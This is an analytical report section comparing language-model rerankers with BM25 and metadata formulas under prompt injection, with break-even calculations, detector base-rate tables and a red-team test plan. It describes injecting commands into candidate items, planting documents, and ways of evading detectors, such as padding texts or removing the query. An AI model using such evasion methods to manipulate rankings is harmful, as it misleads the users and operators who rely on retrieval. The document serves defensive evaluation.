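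### A break-even calculation

Yin and colleagues' nDCG results allow a first estimate of when BM25 becomes the better choice. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.7286 without an attack and an average of 0.1436 across the four attack conditions. BM25 scored 0.5058. If attackers target a share *p* of queries, the two rankers have the same average quality when

$$0.7286 - 0.5850\,p = 0.5058, \qquad p = \frac{0.2228}{0.5850} \approx 0.38$$

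BM25 is therefore better once attackers target more than about 38% of queries. The numerator is the model's advantage over BM25 on clean queries, and the denominator is the drop in the model's score under attack. The same calculation gives 43% for Qwen3-14B, 62% for Gemma-3-4B and 15% for the very small Qwen3-0.6B, which has little advantage on clean queries. Flan-T5-XL has no break-even point because it stayed above BM25 in all four conditions.

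The 38% figure depends on several features of the experiment, some of which raise it and some of which lower it. At face value, it seems to be a strong argument for keeping the model, because few operators face attacks on that share of their queries.

The researchers injected text into every irrelevant candidate, which is the worst case. If a single attacker lowered Llama-3.3-70B's nDCG by 22%, as in the earlier example of ten equally good results, the model would score about 0.57 on attacked queries and would beat BM25 even if every query had one such attacker.

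BM25 also had an easier test, because nobody attacked it. If keyword stuffing lowered its score to 0.30 on attacked queries, BM25 would lose 0.2058 on each, and the break-even point would rise to 0.2228 / (0.5850 − 0.2058), or 59%.

The model's clean advantage can be much smaller than it was here. In Yin and colleagues' Amazon pipeline, reranking BM25's results with Qwen3-8B raised nDCG@10 only from 0.597 to 0.624, partly because the model could only reorder ten products. If an attack there lowered nDCG@10 by 0.1 per query, the break-even point would be 27%. These figures don't apply to a formula based on source and date, which could have a much lower clean score than BM25 on web queries.

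The most serious problem is that an average weights every query equally. Suppose one hidden intrusion harms a security team as much as the model's better ordering of 10,000 ordinary alert lists helps it. If the formula would have kept that alert visible, the model's advantage disappears at about one successful attack per 10,000 lists. Attacks that rare would lower the model's average nDCG by less than 0.0001.

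Attackers also prefer queries where a high rank is worth money, so an operator should calculate a break-even point for each type of query. If nearly all attacks target a few product categories, the operator can use a formula or manual review for those and keep the model for the rest.

### Detectors and base rates

An operator may also want to test a model with a detector in front of it. As with Yin and colleagues' detector, the share of its alarms that are false depends on how rare attacks are. For example, an operator could run 10,000 items through a detector that catches 95% of attacked items and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

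| Share of items attacked | Attacked items caught | Clean items flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 91% |

The detector is the same in every row, but with 1% of items attacked, about half of its alarms are false.

The false-alarm rate can also differ between collections. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) trained a detector that flagged 0.4% of clean passages in a collection about climate claims and 12.6% in one about finance, which contains informal posts by the public. At 12.6%, the middle row of the table would have about 1,247 false alarms, or 93% of all flags.

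Many published tests don't report enough information for an operator to do this calculation. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against planted documents and found that 12 reported no false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence uses. A common alternative is AUROC, which summarises how well a detector's scores separate attacked items from clean ones across all thresholds. It can stay high after the detector has stopped working. In one test, the researchers padded planted medical texts to normal length with shuffled words. At its fixed threshold, their own detector went from missing none of the planted texts to missing 98.6%, but its AUROC was still 0.953. Even with a new threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, it missed 32%.

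### The closest existing comparison

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, ran BM25 and a language model on the same polluted pool of pages. For each of 1,000 web queries, they collected ten Google results and added as many as 20 AI-written pages. In one version, the added pages were polished articles assembled from the real results. In the other, they were misleading articles in which a model had replaced correct names and facts with plausible wrong ones. The table shows the share of the top ten places that the added pages took.

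| Pages added per query | Polished, BM25 | Polished, model | Misleading, BM25 | Misleading, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

The model kept out nearly all the misleading pages and BM25 didn't, so an operator who switched to BM25 to avoid injection could let in more ordinary misinformation. With injected commands, however, most models did far worse than BM25's clean score. The polished pages dominated both rankings, but this did less harm because they contained the correct answer more often than the Google results did.

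The experiment is a limited comparison of the model ranker with BM25. None of the added pages contained text aimed at the ranking model, and the same small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the pages and ranked them. Without added pages, GPT-5-nano ranked only slightly better than BM25, with an nDCG@5 of 0.625 against 0.613.

Comparing a model ranker with BM25 doesn't test a formula that ignores a page's words, because BM25 scores them too. There seems to be no published benchmark that ranks the same items with a language model and with a source-and-date formula while attackers inject content. Such a benchmark is hard to build from the usual test collections because they lack the necessary fields. The collection that Jia and colleagues used for their main test has no authors or dates, and the scientific abstracts that Zhou and colleagues used have no data on links, freshness or publisher reputation.

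### A test plan

An operator who has stored past items with their sources and times of receipt already has the fields needed for the comparison. Both rankers should order the same items as of the same past time, and people should grade the results without knowing which ranker produced them. The operator should choose the source weights, the half-life, the model's prompt and any thresholds on earlier data, and keep them fixed during the comparison. Otherwise the results may only show which ranker was tuned more.

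The attacks should cover different kinds of access, because the two rankers have different weak points.

| What the attacker can do | Test on the model | Test on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an item's text | Commands, false claims and invented reviews | The same edits, plus keyword stuffing if the formula uses words |
| Post on a trusted site | Injected text under the site's name | A plain post that gets the site's full weight |
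| Forge a date | A recent date in the text | A future date, or a new date on an old item |
| Create many accounts | Several pages that repeat one claim | Fake votes and endorsements, or enough items to fill the candidate list |

The operator should report each row separately. An overall average would depend mainly on how many attacks of each kind the tester included. For example, a formula would look excellent in a test made up of text edits. Some attackers have several of these powers, so the operator should also test combinations, such as a newly dated post on a trusted site. Attacks on both rankers should have the same budget of money and attempts.

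The attackers should know how each ranker works, including the formula's weights and half-life. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* describes a suitable attacker, who knows the algorithm and its thresholds, controls several identities, writes every field an author can fill in, and can check whether a document got through. This attacker may also try to make the system distrust honest sources. When the researchers let an attacker use knowledge of their detector, 97.7% of the planted documents got past it. Attackers can also revise their texts, so the operator should report success rates after 1, 5, 10 and 20 attempts, as Caville and colleagues do.

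Each attacked item should go through the whole system, because the retriever may drop it. Starting with one attacked item per query is sensible, and later runs can add more to find where each ranker fails.

The test should include at least one type of attack that is new to everyone who built or tuned the rankers. It should also include more than one type, because the choice of attack can decide which system looks more robust. Tamber and Lin found that GPT-4o never gave a perfect relevance grade to a random passage with the query added at the start. But it still gave a perfect grade 53% of the time to a relevant passage with an unrelated sentence added at the start. A smaller reranker, MonoT5-base, had nearly the opposite pattern. It ranked the random passage first in up to 29% of tests, and the relevant passage with the unrelated sentence first in only 0.4%. These percentages aren't directly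 comparable with GPT-4o's, because ranking a passage first is different from giving it a perfect grade.

Planted texts can also share an accidental feature that makes them easy to catch. At least eight of the 21 evaluations in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* used texts that contained the exact target question. When the researchers deleted the question from the start of such texts and changed nothing else, one published filter missed 76% of them, up from 19%. The retriever still found 93% of the shortened texts. A tester should therefore compare attacked and clean items for length and for exact copies of the query before running any defence.

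The plan also has to include honest items that a formula is likely to rank low. For a news system, the operator could collect stories that a little-known source reported first and others later confirmed, along with false stories from similar sources. Each ranker then orders the archive as it stood when each story appeared. If a model puts 30 of 50 true stories in the top ten but also 28 of 50 false ones, it mostly rewards dramatic claims. If it puts 30 true stories and only five false ones there, a formula that ranks all 100 low misses valuable stories that the model would have ranked highly. The stories should be newer than the model's training data, which might otherwise reveal which ones turned out to be true.

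A small test can't rule out rare failures. If none of 300 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Several attacks on the same query aren't independent tests. Zhou and colleagues made four crafted pages per query, so they based their cautious 95% interval on the number of queries. The interval for the drop in exposure with BM25 runs from 63 to 94 percentage points.

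### Changing only the text

Some designs come with a stronger claim, that an item's text has no effect on the order at all. An operator can check this without writing a single attack:

```
before = rank(items)
for item in items:
    for text in [empty, random_words, text_of_another_item,
                 false_byline, future_date]:
        changed = copy(items)
        changed[item].text = text      # same source and time of receipt
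        assert rank(changed) == before
```

Here "text" means everything the author can write, including the title, the byline and the stated date. The operator has to change the text before the item enters the system, so that the software recalculates any field it derives from the text. If the operator changes only the stored text, an "importance" field that a model filled in earlier would keep its old value, and the check would pass when it should fail. The clock and any random choices have to stay the same between runs, and the operator should clear stored scores.

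One change in the order is enough to disprove the claim. The cause may be harmless, such as a step that removes near-duplicates, but it still gives authors a way to affect the ranking. Finding no change is weaker evidence. If one text in 100 would change the order, a test with 300 random texts would miss the problem about 5% of the time, and a much longer test could still miss a rare trigger. The operator should therefore also read the code and trace every input to the formula.

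Looser designs need a weaker check. If the system uses text to choose candidates, any two items that remain candidates after the change should keep their relative order. With a capped model term or bands, items may change places, but only within the limits described earlier. These limits should hold for any model output, so the tester can replace the model with a program that returns the most extreme values and run thousands of checks with very little compute.
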